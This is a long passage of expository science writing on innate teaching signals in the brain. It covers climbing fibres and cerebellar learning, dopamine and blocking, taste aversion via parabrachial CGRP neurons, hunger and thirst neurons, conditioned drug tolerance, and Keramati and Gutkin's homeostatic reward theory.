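The paper calls this a subtle reduction in the signal, which fairly describes the background rate but not the response to the puff. Still, the fibres were still firing, nobody was suppressing them at the moment of the puff, and the Purkinje cells could evidently still learn, since they had learned from laser stimulation. Nothing prevented the mice from learning from simple spikes or the reflex blink, if either could have taught them. The experimenters knew which mouse was in which group, but software measured the eyelid from video, and the difference between the groups was large.

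The accident is also a warning for other experiments, because the experimental tool had changed the circuit before anyone switched on the laser. Neuroscientists often identify Purkinje cells by their spontaneous complex spikes. Had they done so here, they would have excluded the most damaged cells and underestimated the problem.

*Acquisition phase-specific contribution of climbing fiber transmission to cerebellum-dependent motor memory* adds evidence that the fibres are needed for learning and not for performance. It reports silencing climbing fibres in mice at different stages of learning an eye movement that compensates for a moving scene. Silencing during training impaired learning. Silencing afterwards, while the memory was consolidating or when the mice had to use it, did not erase the memory or prevent its use. If the circuit simply needed climbing fibres to work properly, silencing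 them should have disrupted the later stages too.

### The loop that turns the teacher down

If the puff kept driving the olive at full strength, learning would have no obvious point at which to stop. The inhibitory pathway from the cerebellar nuclei to the olive provides one. In a trained animal, the loop should work as follows:

1. The light makes the trained Purkinje cells pause, which frees the cerebellar nuclei to start the blink.
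2. The pause also frees other, smaller cells in the nuclei. These send axons back to the part of the olive that serves the same eyelid, where they release the inhibitory transmitter GABA. This inhibition builds up over tens of milliseconds.
3. The puff arrives and excites the olive, but the inhibition cancels some or all of the effect.
4. Few extra climbing-fibre impulses reach the Purkinje cells, so the synapses for the light stay roughly as they are.

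This amounts to the subtraction in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, so a single loop of this kind could produce most of the standard effects of conditioning:

| Trial | Excitation from the puff | Inhibition from the nuclei | Climbing-fibre firing | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New light, puff | Strong | Little | Well above resting rate | The light gains strength |
| Trained light, puff | Strong | Strong | Near resting rate | Little change |
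| Trained light with new tone, puff | Strong | Strong | Near resting rate | The tone gains little (blocking) |
| Trained light, no puff | None | Strong | Below resting rate | The light loses strength (extinction) |
| Two cues trained separately, now together, puff | Strong | Extra strong | Below resting rate | Both lose strength (overexpectation) |

Jeansok Kim, David Krupa and Thompson tested the third row in 1998. They first trained rabbits to blink at a tone, then added a light and continued with the same puff. During this second stage, they infused the olive with picrotoxin, which stops GABA from inhibiting neurons. The drug prevented blocking, so the rabbits learned about the light as well. Recordings of cerebellar activity also showed that input from the olive weakened as rabbits learned.

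This result is important because it ties a behavioural effect with many possible explanations to a particular nucleus. A closed eyelid would also weaken the signal from the puff, but picrotoxin in the olive does not open the eye, so shielding alone can't explain the blocking. If rabbits had learned about the light but failed to show it, a drug that let the puff's signal through to the cerebellum should have made little difference. However, the drug affected all inhibition in the olive while it lasted, and a generally more active olive might help an animal learn about any cue.

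Javier Medina, William Nores and Mauk tested extinction in rabbits in 2002. When they blocked inhibition in the olive, trained rabbits kept blinking at the tone when it was played alone, instead of gradually losing the response. Blocking excitation there with another drug made the rabbits lose the response, even though the tone was still paired with the stimulus to the eye. Medina's group concluded that a brief drop in climbing-fibre activity is a teaching signal with the opposite effect to a burst. This would help explain how an animal can learn when an expected event doesn't happen.

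Svitlana Zbarska, James Bloedel and Vlastislav Bracha objected in 2008 to the second half of that experiment. They argued that the drug disturbs the whole cerebellum, and that the rabbits stopped blinking because the circuit was not working properly rather than because they had unlearned anything. Olivia Kim, Shogo Ohmae and Medina avoided this problem in 2020 by using light to excite the inhibitory pathway to the olive in mice, which was enough to extinguish the learned blink.

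In a loop like this, the genome has to specify only where the outcome signal comes from and where the learner's output subtracts from it.

### An error signal that teaches in only one direction

The clearest exception comes from the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. In *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning*, Kimpo, Rinaldi and colleagues followed their recordings from monkeys with stimulation in mice.

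In principle, the same climbing fibre can strengthen or weaken the reflex, depending on when it fires. If fibres on the right side of the cerebellum fire while the head is turning right, Purkinje cells there should learn to fire less during right turns, which strengthens the reflex. If the same fibres fire during left turns, the Purkinje cells should learn to fire less during left turns, and the reflex should weaken.

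The researchers rotated mice from side to side once a second for half an hour, in the dark so that they saw no image slip. On every cycle, they activated climbing fibres on each side with a 15-millisecond pulse of light, timed to imitate one kind of error or the other. They compared these mice with mice that were only rotated, because rotation alone slightly weakens the reflex.

Pulses timed to strengthen the reflex left it stronger than in the comparison group, right after training and two hours later. Three pulses per cycle had a larger effect than one. Pulses timed to weaken the reflex did not bring it below the comparison group's level, whether the mice received one pulse or three, on one side or both. The mice could learn a decrease, however, since their reflex weakened more when they watched a suitably moving scene during the rotation than with rotation alone.

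This matches the recordings from two monkeys, in which a climbing-fibre impulse preceded a drop of about 8 simple spikes a second on the next trial only during training for an increase. An unnatural pattern of pulses therefore can't easily explain the laser's failure, because the natural pattern failed too.

Kimpo and colleagues looked in the Purkinje cells for an explanation of the difference. Short complex spikes can be weak teaching signals, but the complex spikes were longer when the reflex was weakening. The pause after each one was about equally long in both kinds of training. The rate of simple spikes was also not already too low to fall further. The Purkinje cells did change gradually during training to weaken the reflex, so something was teaching them or the circuits that feed them, but it remains unclear what.

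The paper describes the difference as gating, meaning that the state of the cerebellum determines whether an error signal has any effect. One suggestion is that the brain uses different mechanisms to correct reflexes that are too strong and too weak because a reflex that is too strong is more harmful, as it can make the eyes unstable.

### Many fibres at once

Two studies from 2026 describe such a gate in detail. They start from an old puzzle. Climbing fibres let calcium into Purkinje cells, which allows learning, but they also excite small nearby neurons called molecular layer interneurons. These interneurons work against learning by inhibiting the Purkinje cells and so reducing the calcium.

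Santos-Valencia, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing fibres recruit disinhibition to enhance Purkinje cell calcium signals*, resolve the puzzle with two types of interneuron. Type 1 interneurons inhibit Purkinje cells, and type 2 interneurons inhibit type 1, so type 2 activity reduces the inhibition of Purkinje cells. Duke University School of Medicine's *Hidden circuit helps the brain learn from mistakes* explains that climbing fibres preferentially target type 2, and that the effect is strongest when several fibres fire together.

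The lead author's dissertation, *Climbing Fibers Selectively Recruit Disinhibitory Interneurons to Enhance Dendritic Calcium Signals* (Santos Valencia, 2026), reports recordings from the cerebellar cortex of mice. After spontaneous complex spikes, type 2 cells were strongly active and type 1 cells were strongly inhibited. Air puffs to the cornea excited every type 2 cell that responded, but excited some type 1 cells and suppressed others, because signals from the puff also reach the interneurons through mossy fibres. The type 1 cells that received simultaneous input from several climbing fibres were strongly inhibited. Purkinje dendrites that the puff activated together also took in more calcium.

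These recordings did not show whether learning depends on the gate. Park and colleagues (*Nature Neuroscience*, May 2026) tested this. They mapped the connections and found the same chain from climbing fibres through one kind of interneuron to another. The first kind receives input from several fibres. When they disrupted the inhibition between interneurons in mice, climbing fibres could no longer instruct motor learning.

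A climbing fibre firing alone therefore seems to teach little, whereas a group firing together opens the gate and teaches. This partly explains how the cerebellum ignores background impulses, although those are partly synchronised too. It may also explain why a weakened signal abolished learning in Silva's mice instead of slowing it, since the gate might hardly open if too few fibres respond to each puff at the same instant. Synchrony could conceivably explain the one-sided learning in the eye reflex as well, because two kinds of training could drive each fibre equally often but synchronise the fibres to different degrees.

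The finding also changes how to read stimulation experiments. A laser or an electrode makes many fibres fire at the same instant, and so probably forces the gate open. *Climbing Fiber Regulation of Spontaneous Purkinje Cell Activity and Cerebellum-Dependent Blink Responses* (Zucca, Rasmussen and Bengtsson, 2016) had already warned that direct stimulation may exaggerate the effects of climbing fibres for this reason, and that even a small rise in the olive's activity can change every part of the loop, including the olive. Laser evidence that the signal is sufficient for learning may thus apply only to strong, synchronous signals, and doesn't show that every impulse in the same fibres teaches something.

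### Walking and touch

Blinks and eye reflexes involve few muscles and an obvious error. Walking is more complex because each leg's movement affects the others and no single reflex indicates what the animal should have done. Researchers study it on a treadmill with two belts, one for each side of the body. When one belt runs faster, mice and people limp at first, then adjust their steps until their gait is more even. This adjustment depends on the cerebellum.

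Mice need climbing fibres for the rapid part of this adjustment in step timing, according to the conference abstract *Climbing Fiber Instructive Signals for Locomotor Learning*, which comes from the Champalimaud Center for the Unknown in Lisbon, where Silva's experiments also took place. Interfering with the fibres on one side either abolished or enhanced the learning, depending on the phase of the step. When both belts ran at the same speed, the same interference taught the mice an uneven gait, in either direction.

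The dependence on phase is the most persuasive evidence, since damage to the cerebellum would be unlikely to improve learning at one point in the step and prevent it at another. The two-way effect also differs from the eye reflex, where stimulation produced learning in only one direction. However, the abstract doesn't give group sizes or establish what the fibres signal during a normal limp. An experimenter can teach a mouse to walk unevenly by activating or silencing the right fibres at the right moment, but a teacher inside the brain would need to detect which leg was early or late.

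*Cerebellar climbing fibers impact experience-dependent plasticity in the mouse primary somatosensory cortex* tested whether climbing fibres can influence learning outside the cerebellum. Mice received eight puffs of air a second on their whiskers for five minutes. In 12 mice, neurons in the part of the cerebral cortex that handles touch then responded more strongly to the whiskers for at least an hour. In 11 others, light also activated climbing fibres once a second during the puffs, and the same type of neuron came to respond less strongly.

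The study traced the effect to signals that travel from the cerebellum through the zona incerta, a region below the thalamus, and then through the thalamus to the cortex. There they increase the activity of inhibitory cells that act on the dendrites of the main neurons. Exciting these inhibitory cells in four mice prevented the strengthening even without climbing-fibre stimulation, and silencing them in three mice restored it despite the stimulation.

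Climbing fibres normally fire about once a second anyway, so the effect can't simply come from more impulses than usual. It more likely comes from the fibres firing together, 45 milliseconds after a whisker puff. The result shows that the olive can affect circuits far beyond those it is known to teach. But here it acted more like a switch than a teaching signal, because the experiment gives no evidence that the cortical neurons' new responses were any closer to what the mouse needed.

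### Teaching fear without a shock

As with the blink, an early experiment on fear showed that stimulating the teaching signal was enough to cause learning, and later work qualified that result. In 2010 Joshua Johansen and colleagues made the main neurons of the lateral amygdala, where signals about tones and shocks converge, sensitive to light in rats. They played the rats a tone and activated these neurons with a laser instead of giving a shock. Later the tone alone made the rats freeze.

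The training was strong and repeated many times. In 2014 Johansen's group used milder training, closer to what an animal might meet in daily life. Activating the amygdala neurons was no longer enough, and the rats learned only if the researchers also engaged neuromodulators, chemicals such as noradrenaline that the brain releases widely in response to important events. Silencing the same neurons during real shocks impaired learning, so their activity was necessary for both the memory and the change in the amygdala's responses.

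Both experiments acted on the learner rather than its teacher. The laser excited the neurons whose inputs change during fear learning, so the 2010 result is more like stimulating Purkinje cells directly than stimulating climbing fibres. It shows that strong activity in the excited neurons at the right moment can replace a shock. Inactivating the periaqueductal grey still provides better evidence of where that activity normally comes from, although the drug acted for much longer than a shock lasts.

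Fear learning may have its own feedback loop. In 2017, Takaaki Ozawa, Johansen and colleagues described a pathway that runs from the amygdala to the periaqueductal grey and on to the lower brainstem. A cue that already predicts shock engages this pathway, which reduces the response to the shock. Interrupting the pathway led rats to form stronger fear memories. If that is right, two separate brain systems have a similar arrangement, in which the learner's output weakens a signal from the body before it can drive more learning.

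### Undoing blocking with dopamine

The key test for dopamine was whether a well-timed burst could make an animal learn something it would otherwise ignore. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues ran this test in 2013 using Kamin's blocking procedure. Rats learned that a sound predicted sugar water, and the researchers then added a light to the sound. A separate experiment had confirmed that the sound blocked learning about the light under these conditions.

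While the rats collected the expected sugar water, a laser excited their dopamine neurons for a second. When the cue light later came on by itself, these rats went to the sugar-water port more than two comparison groups did. One had received the same stimulation between trials, and the other lacked the light-sensitive protein. So the effect depended on the timing of the dopamine, not on the total amount or the laser itself. In a second test, stimulation when an expected reward failed to come made rats slower to stop responding to the cue.

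This result is expected if dopamine carries a prediction error, but also if dopamine is simply rewarding. Rats will press a lever to have these neurons stimulated, so the laser may have made the sugar water seem better than expected, and a real improvement in the reward would also have undone the blocking. The experiment shows that dopamine can drive learning about a cue, but not whether the artificial burst acted as the error signal itself or caused an error by making the reward seem better.

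Melissa Sharpe and colleagues separated these possibilities to some extent in 2017 by leaving reward out of the first stage. Rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. This learning can be blocked in the same way, and stimulating dopamine neurons at the transition between the cues undid the blocking. Suppressing the neurons at the transition prevented normal learning. The rats showed what they had learned only after the second cue was later paired with food. If dopamine merely made a cue feel valuable, it should not have taught the rats which cue followed which.

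There is therefore evidence that dopamine, like climbing fibre activity, is both sufficient and necessary for learning, although dopamine's role extends beyond learning about reward. The dopamine stimulation experiments are weaker evidence about a hardwired teacher. Steinberg's rats would have learned about the light whatever had caused the dopamine burst, so the experiment can't identify the earlier circuit that makes dopamine neurons respond to sugar as a reward.

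## Experiments on hunger, thirst, sickness and drug tolerance

When a rat drinks sugar water, its dopamine neurons can respond almost immediately, long before the sugar gives the rat any energy. Similar delays between an act and its effect occur throughout bodily regulation. Water takes many minutes to pass from the gut into the blood, so an animal that kept drinking until its blood returned to normal would drink far too much. A meal takes hours to digest, and a poison may cause no symptoms until the animal has done many other things.

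Animals therefore have to regulate their bodies partly by prediction, and they need a signal to train those predictions. The body's sensors for salt, sugar, temperature and toxins are obvious candidates to provide it, since the genome builds them and they respond to what the animal needs, but their signals come late. The temporal-difference rule can bridge a delay by passing value back along a chain of cues, but there is usually no such chain between a meal and the nausea that follows it.

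### Taste and illness

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling published *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, which reported an experiment on which cues rats associate with illness. Each time a thirsty rat licked a spout, it got flavoured water and set off a flash of light and a click. Some rats then became ill, either from X-rays or from lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. Others got an electric shock to the feet. The experimenters later tested the two kinds of cue separately, offering flavoured water without the light or click, and plain water with both.

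The rats that had fallen ill avoided the flavoured water but went on drinking the "bright-noisy" water. The shocked rats did the reverse.

This crossed pattern can't be explained by the flavour being easier to notice, because the shocked rats would then have avoided it too. It is also hard to reconcile with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which multiplies one number for the cue (α) by another for the outcome (β). The flavour's α would have to be higher than the light's to fit the sick rats but lower to fit the shocked rats, so the rule needs a separate number for each pairing of cue and outcome.

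In 1982 Gary Gemberling and Michael Domjan found a similar bias in one-day-old rats, which linked illness to a taste and shock to a texture. Older rats could have learned the bias from experience, since food causes most stomach aches, but one-day-old rats have had little chance to. So the genome probably supplies the signal for illness and also limits which context signals this teacher can train.

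The signal seems to pass through a small group of cells in the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. These cells are called CGRP neurons because they release calcitonin gene-related peptide. In 2015, Matthew Carter, Sung Han and Richard Palmiter gave mice a new taste and then stimulated these neurons with light. The mice later avoided the taste, although nothing had made them ill. Silencing the neurons weakened the aversion that lithium chloride normally produces.

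### How a late signal finds the right flavour

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how the brain links illness to a flavour tasted earlier. Mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, and half an hour later the researchers injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, the mice could choose between the Kool-Aid and water. Mice that had first tasted the Kool-Aid on the day of the injection strongly avoided it, while those that had also drunk it on four earlier days without harm still preferred it to water.

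This is latent inhibition, the slower learning about familiar cues. It is useful here because a food that has been safe four times is unlikely to have caused the illness. The researchers also used it to search the brain for regions that responded more to the Kool-Aid when it was new than when it was familiar, and that still showed this difference during the illness and at the test. A network in the amygdala met all three conditions, most clearly the central amygdala, to which the CGRP neurons send axons.

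Zimmerman and colleagues considered three ways in which the flavour and the illness could meet there:

- the neurons that respond to the flavour keep firing until the illness arrives;
- those neurons fall quiet, and the illness signal switches them on again;
- the illness signal activates other neurons, which join the memory of the flavour later.

To choose between these possibilities, the researchers recorded from the same neurons in the central amygdala on the day of training and at the later test. The new flavour activated 34% of the neurons, while plain water activated 11%. Nearly all of them became less active when the mouse stopped drinking, which is evidence against the first possibility. Half an hour later, with the mice in a different box so that the original surroundings could not act as a reminder, the researchers stimulated the CGRP neurons. The neurons that had responded to the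 flavour fired again, in time with each burst of the laser, while those that had responded to water barely reacted. Lithium chloride had much the same effect, but not in mice whose CGRP neurons the researchers had destroyed.

The flavour neurons that the CGRP stimulation had reactivated most strongly responded more to the flavour at the test, while the others hardly changed.

So the illness signal can act on the right flavour because the neurons for a recent new taste stay unusually easy to excite. A chemical trace may keep them in this state. In the central amygdala, new flavours raised the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A, and the rise outlasted the neurons' firing. Familiar flavours had little effect on it. *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) adds acetylcholine as a second candidate.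 Parabrachial neurons release it in the central amygdala both while a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine made central amygdala neurons respond more strongly to other inputs for long enough to span the delay between flavour and illness. Interfering with its release in living mice weakened the learning.

The mice tasted only one new flavour, with water as the comparison, so the experiments do not establish that illness would reactivate the representation of the correct flavour if there were two new ones. Also, nobody has blocked the reactivation while leaving the illness signal intact. Destroying the CGRP neurons removes both, so the reactivation could be a by-product of learning that happens some other way.

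The CGRP neurons are also less uniform than they appear in the stimulation experiments. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, imaged them individually. When hungry mice drank a liquid diet, 23% of the neurons became active within seconds of a bout of licking. Lithium chloride activated 43%, and only 4% responded to both. When the researchers silenced the CGRP neurons while mice drank a new sweetener, but not during the illness that followed, the mice developed no aversion to the sweetener.

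One part of this small nucleus therefore seems to carry the teaching signal and another part to carry information about the cue. A laser that excites the whole population mixes the two. There is still good evidence that illness-activated CGRP neurons teach the aversion. Stimulating them produces the aversion without the illness, and Zimmerman and colleagues found that blocking their path to the central amygdala during the illness weakens learning. Blocking that path did not abolish learning, probably because other branches of the same neurons contribute.

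### Hunger and thirst

Hunger and thirst are states that build up slowly, unlike sickness, which is an event. Hunger depends heavily on AgRP neurons in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. These neurons fire more when the body is short of energy, and stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. Neurons in the subfornical organ, which lies outside the blood-brain barrier, sense dehydration, and stimulating them similarly drives drinking.

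These neurons could teach an animal by making food more rewarding while they are active, or their activity could be unpleasant, so that the animal learns to prefer whatever reduces it. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) distinguished these possibilities by changing the neurons' activity without giving any nutrients.

Researchers gave well-fed mice two flavours of calorie-free gel and stimulated their AgRP neurons whenever they ate one of the flavours. The mice came to like that flavour less. In hungry mice, the researchers instead used a drug to silence the neurons while the mice ate one of the flavours, and preference for that flavour rose. Hungry mice also spent more time in a chamber where their AgRP neurons had been silenced, but well-fed mice, whose AgRP neurons already had little activity, did not.

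In another test, the laser came on each time a mouse entered one side of a box. Over seven sessions the mice increasingly avoided that side, and they kept avoiding it even after the laser was turned off. Stimulating thirst neurons in the subfornical organ produced the same avoidance. According to Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*, a Stanford group led by Liqun Luo also concluded that activity in another set of thirst neurons is unpleasant.

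The effect is weak compared with pain or nausea. Stimulating AgRP neurons after mice tried a new taste did not make them avoid it. Mice also failed to learn to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to switch the neurons off, although hungry mice readily press levers for food. Betley and colleagues conclude that the signal can teach an animal which places and flavours to prefer, but does not easily teach it a new action. The stimulation takes minutes to make a mouse eat, so the relief after a lever press may have come too slowly for the mouse to connect it with the press.

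Their most revealing test used mice that already knew how to press a lever for food pellets. Each pellet required seven more presses than the last. One group was hungry. The other was well fed, but a laser kept its AgRP neurons active for the whole session, regardless of what the mice ate. At first both groups worked equally hard. Over 15 sessions the hungry mice kept pressing, while the stimulated mice slowed down until they pressed little more than mice with no stimulation. The stimulated mice still ate as much as before when they didn't have to work for food. They seem to have become less willing to work for it because eating never brought relief.

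*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) reports a result that seems to conflict with Betley's. The researchers stimulated AgRP neurons before a meal and stopped when the food arrived. The mice came to prefer the food that followed the stimulation, and after a single trial they overate it. The paper attributes this to a lasting after-effect of the stimulation, which might have made food more rewarding. The two findings are compatible if timing matters, since the unpleasant signal continued during eating in Betley's experiments but had already stopped in these. Still, together they make it hard to treat AgRP activity as a plain punishment.

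### Hunger that ends before the meal

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded from AgRP neurons in mice that had fasted overnight. When a pellet of chow appeared in the cage, the neurons' activity dropped within seconds, and on average 96% of the drop came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect. Physiologists had assumed that AgRP neurons stop firing gradually, as nutrients and hormones reach them through the blood.

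Thirst neurons behave similarly. In 2016 Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues found that neurons in the subfornical organ become less active within about a minute of the start of drinking, well before the water could change the blood. Cooling the mouth alone reduces their activity somewhat. The same neurons become more active shortly after a mouse starts to eat, which makes sense because a dry meal will soon draw on the body's water.

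Some of this anticipation is clearly learned. Betley and colleagues gave mice a cue of light and sound, lasting a fifth of a second, before a spout delivered liquid food. At first the cue slightly raised AgRP activity. After many pairings the cue lowered it, and eating then had little further effect.

The drop at the sight of chow is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues saw it on every mouse's first trial, but the mice had been eating chow for weeks. Their chocolate test is more informative because none of the mice had encountered chocolate before, yet their neurons responded on the first trial. The response became faster with practice, its time constant falling from 40 to 17 seconds by the fourth trial. Both findings could be explained by an unlearned sensitivity to rich smells that experience sharpens, or by learning about other foods that carried over to chocolate. The effect of a cool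 mouth on thirst looks built in, although adult mice have had many chances to learn what cool liquid does.

The body's actual state corrects these predictions, whatever their origin. AgRP activity rose again when the researchers took the food away, and soon after a hungry mouse touched a block of wood and found that it wasn't food. Activity stayed low only when the mouse ate a real meal. A fall in hunger can therefore reward an animal for reaching food, at a moment when the connection is easy to learn. Slower signals from the gut and blood determine whether the fall lasts.

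This complicates the idea that hunger neurons are hardwired teachers. Their link to the body's energy stores doesn't depend on learning, but their response to the arbitrary light and sound does.

### Correcting a disturbance in advance

A meal is also a disturbance, because it adds a lot of sugar to the blood. The pancreas releases insulin to move the sugar into the tissues. Some insulin enters the blood within minutes of the first taste of food, before the sugar from the meal arrives, because the brainstem signals the pancreas through the vagus nerve. This early release keeps the peak in blood sugar lower than it would be if insulin were released only after blood sugar had risen.

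The taste of food can trigger this early release of insulin with little or no training, but animals can also learn to release it in response to other cues. In 1977 Stephen Woods and colleagues reported that rats fed at the same time each day released insulin at that time even when no food came, and that a smell that regularly came before food could also trigger the release. In people the early release is small and varies a lot from person to person, so its practical importance is less certain.

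Drugs are a cleaner test because animals did not evolve to expect injections. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which animals received ethanol every day after a distinctive cue. The ethanol greatly lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

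The animals had evidently learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared, and on days with ethanol this warming cancelled the drug's effect. If their bodies had simply become less sensitive to ethanol, the cue alone should not have raised their temperature.

The same kind of learning may determine whether a heroin user survives. Heroin suppresses breathing, and regular users become tolerant to doses that would kill a beginner. In *The heroin overdose mystery*, Siegel (2016) argues that part of this tolerance is a learned response to the user's usual place and routine for taking the drug. He retells the case of K.J., a man in Budapest who had injected at home with his wife for about four years. In 1999 he injected about the same dose as the day before, but alone in a public toilet to hide it from her, and died. Others who had bought from the same dealer were unharmed, and the morphine in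 his blood (the body converts heroin to morphine) was a fraction of what normally kills an experienced user.

Cases like K.J.'s are not rare. A toxicologist in Detroit reported in 1977 that about three-quarters of people who died of heroin overdoses had no more morphine in their blood than heroin users who had died by homicide. In interviews in Newark and Barcelona, most overdose survivors said they had taken the drug somewhere new. These reports could have other explanations, including faulty memory and other drugs taken at the same time, so the argument depends on animal experiments.

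In the best known of these, *Heroin "Overdose" Death* (Siegel, Hinson and colleagues, 1982) compared rats with the same history of heroin. The rats had daily injections into a vein for 30 days, according to the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy. They received heroin in one setting and a sugar solution in another. Then all of them got a larger dose of heroin than usual. The death rates in the first two rows below come from Florida Tech's *Classically Conditioned Drug Tolerance*. The third row is for rats that had never had heroin before.

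| Earlier heroin | Setting for the large dose | Rats that died |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Where they usually got heroin | 32% |
| Yes | Where they had only ever got sugar solution | 64% |
| No | No earlier heroin setting | 96% |

The rats in the second row were as familiar with the room as those in the first, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference, but they had no cue for heroin. By this rough measure, the cues accounted for about half of the protection that earlier heroin gave, and the other half did not depend on the setting. *Narrative review of the scientific and methodological explanations for 101 mechanisms* attributes opioid tolerance to many changes, most of them in how neurons respond to the drug, so learning explains only part of it.

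A cue for a drug can produce the opposite of the drug's effect. According to Siegel, this is because the animal learns the nervous system's correction for the drug's direct effect, not the effect itself. Slow breathing triggers such a correction, which is why a first dose usually isn't fatal, and the animal learns to make the correction earlier.

This is how feedback-error learning works, with a reflex training a controller that acts in advance. The heroin experiment is better evidence of how much a learned correction can matter, but deaths are an indirect measure and don't show how the rats breathed when they met the cue. The ethanol experiment is therefore better evidence that such a correction exists.

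Correcting in advance is risky because the cue may be wrong. If an animal warms itself in anticipation of ethanol and none comes, it pushes its own temperature away from normal.

### Reward as a fall in need

Reinforcement learning theory usually takes reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin propose a formula for it, which updates Clark Hull's idea from the 1940s that animals learn whatever reduces a drive. They treat the state of the body as a set of numbers, such as temperature, blood sugar and water balance. Each number h has a set point h*, its ideal value. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

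D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the needs, and n and m are constants that set the shape of the function. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is its deficit squared. Food then has these values:

| Change in the body | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit falls from 10 to 5 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
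| Deficit falls from 5 to 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Surplus grows from 0 to 5 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

The same five units of food are three times as rewarding to the hungrier animal, and they become punishing once it has had enough. The same formula also makes needs compete, so a very thirsty animal gets less reward from eating. If the animal in the first row also has a water deficit of 10, eating lowers its drive from about 141 to 103, which gives a reward of 38 instead of 75.

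The rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Going from a deficit of 10 straight to the set point earns 75 + 25 = 100. Overshooting by 5 and coming back also earns 100, because the animal loses 25 and then gains it back. An animal that valued future rewards as highly as present ones would therefore have no reason to avoid the detour, or to eat today instead of next week. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if the animal discounts the future, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, which is their explanation for why animals should be impatient.

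The theory also accounts for learned tolerance. Suppose ethanol will lower an animal's temperature by two degrees, and the animal can warm itself by one degree beforehand. The warming raises the drive to 1 for a while, but the ethanol then lowers its temperature to only one degree below normal, so the drive peaks at 1 instead of 4. A simulated animal that could choose between warming itself and doing nothing learned to warm itself, and its temperature changed over the trials much as the real animals' had.

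Eating reduces the deficit only after a delay, too late to reward the first bite, which is a problem for the formula. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain estimates the reduction from taste and smell. They point to an experiment in which thirsty birds could peck a key for water. The birds learned to peck when the water came by mouth, but not when it went directly into the stomach through a tube, although both relieved their thirst equally well. Such an estimate can be wrong, which might be why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

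But the gut must matter more to learning than the bird experiment suggests. Rats come to prefer a flavour if experimenters pump nutrients into their stomachs while they taste it, and mice reject a flavour that came before nausea. Keramati and Gutkin allow that either evolution or learning could have produced the estimate. The evidence fits a two-stage system, in which slow signals from the gut train the value of a taste and the taste then immediately rewards whatever the animal did to get it.

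The results for hunger neurons only partly fit the theory. Mice prefer places and flavours paired with a fall in AgRP activity, as expected if that activity is the drive. But a fall in drive should also reinforce lever pressing, and Betley and colleagues could not train mice to press a lever to reduce AgRP activity.

Another problem with rewarding an estimated fall in need is that an animal can gain from looking at food it can't eat. Suppose seeing food lowers the estimated drive by 25, and the drive returns one step later when the food turns out to be out of reach. If the animal values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one, it gains 25 and loses 22.5, for a net gain of 2.5.

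### Salt that becomes attractive at once

In most of these experiments, the animal could gradually learn what a cue was worth. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested what happens when the body's needs change too fast for such learning.

Rats were placed in a chamber where metal levers came out of the walls. One lever, paired with its own sound, signaled that a tube would squirt salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped in disgust. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press the levers. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

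The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that make the body lose sodium and create a strong appetite for salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so these rats had never been in that state. The next day the levers came out again, with no salt water or sugar water.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the new appetite hadn't made levers attractive in general. The researchers let them taste the salt water again only after this, and the rats now mostly seemed to like it. Tasting it didn't make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats had lost most of their interest in the lever.

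A learner that stores a single value for each cue could not have done this. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −1 after training, salt is now worth +1, and each taste closes a fifth of the gap between them. When the lever first reappears, its value is still −1, because the rats have not tasted salt since its worth changed. One taste would raise the lever's value to −0.60, a second to −0.28 and a third to −0.02, and it would turn positive only after a fourth.

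Two modifications of the stored-value explanation also fail. If the brain multiplied the stored value by the strength of the current need, a negative value would only become more negative as the need grew. Storing a separate value for each state of the body wouldn't help either, because the rats had no experience from which to learn a value for this state.

The rats must have learned that the lever predicted salt specifically, while something else determined whether salt was good. That judgement could not have come from experience with salt deficiency, so it was probably innate, and it acted on the learned expectation as soon as the lever evoked it. Byrnes explains the result with a similar division between a learned prediction of salt and hardwired circuitry that responds to that prediction according to the body's needs.

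One version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory can account for the experiment. In that version, the animal learns which outcome to expect and then works out how much that outcome would reduce its present drive. This animal would want the salt lever immediately, provided that the formula for drive already included sodium. The version in which the animal learns only how rewarding each cue has been fails, as do other theories that rely on stored values.

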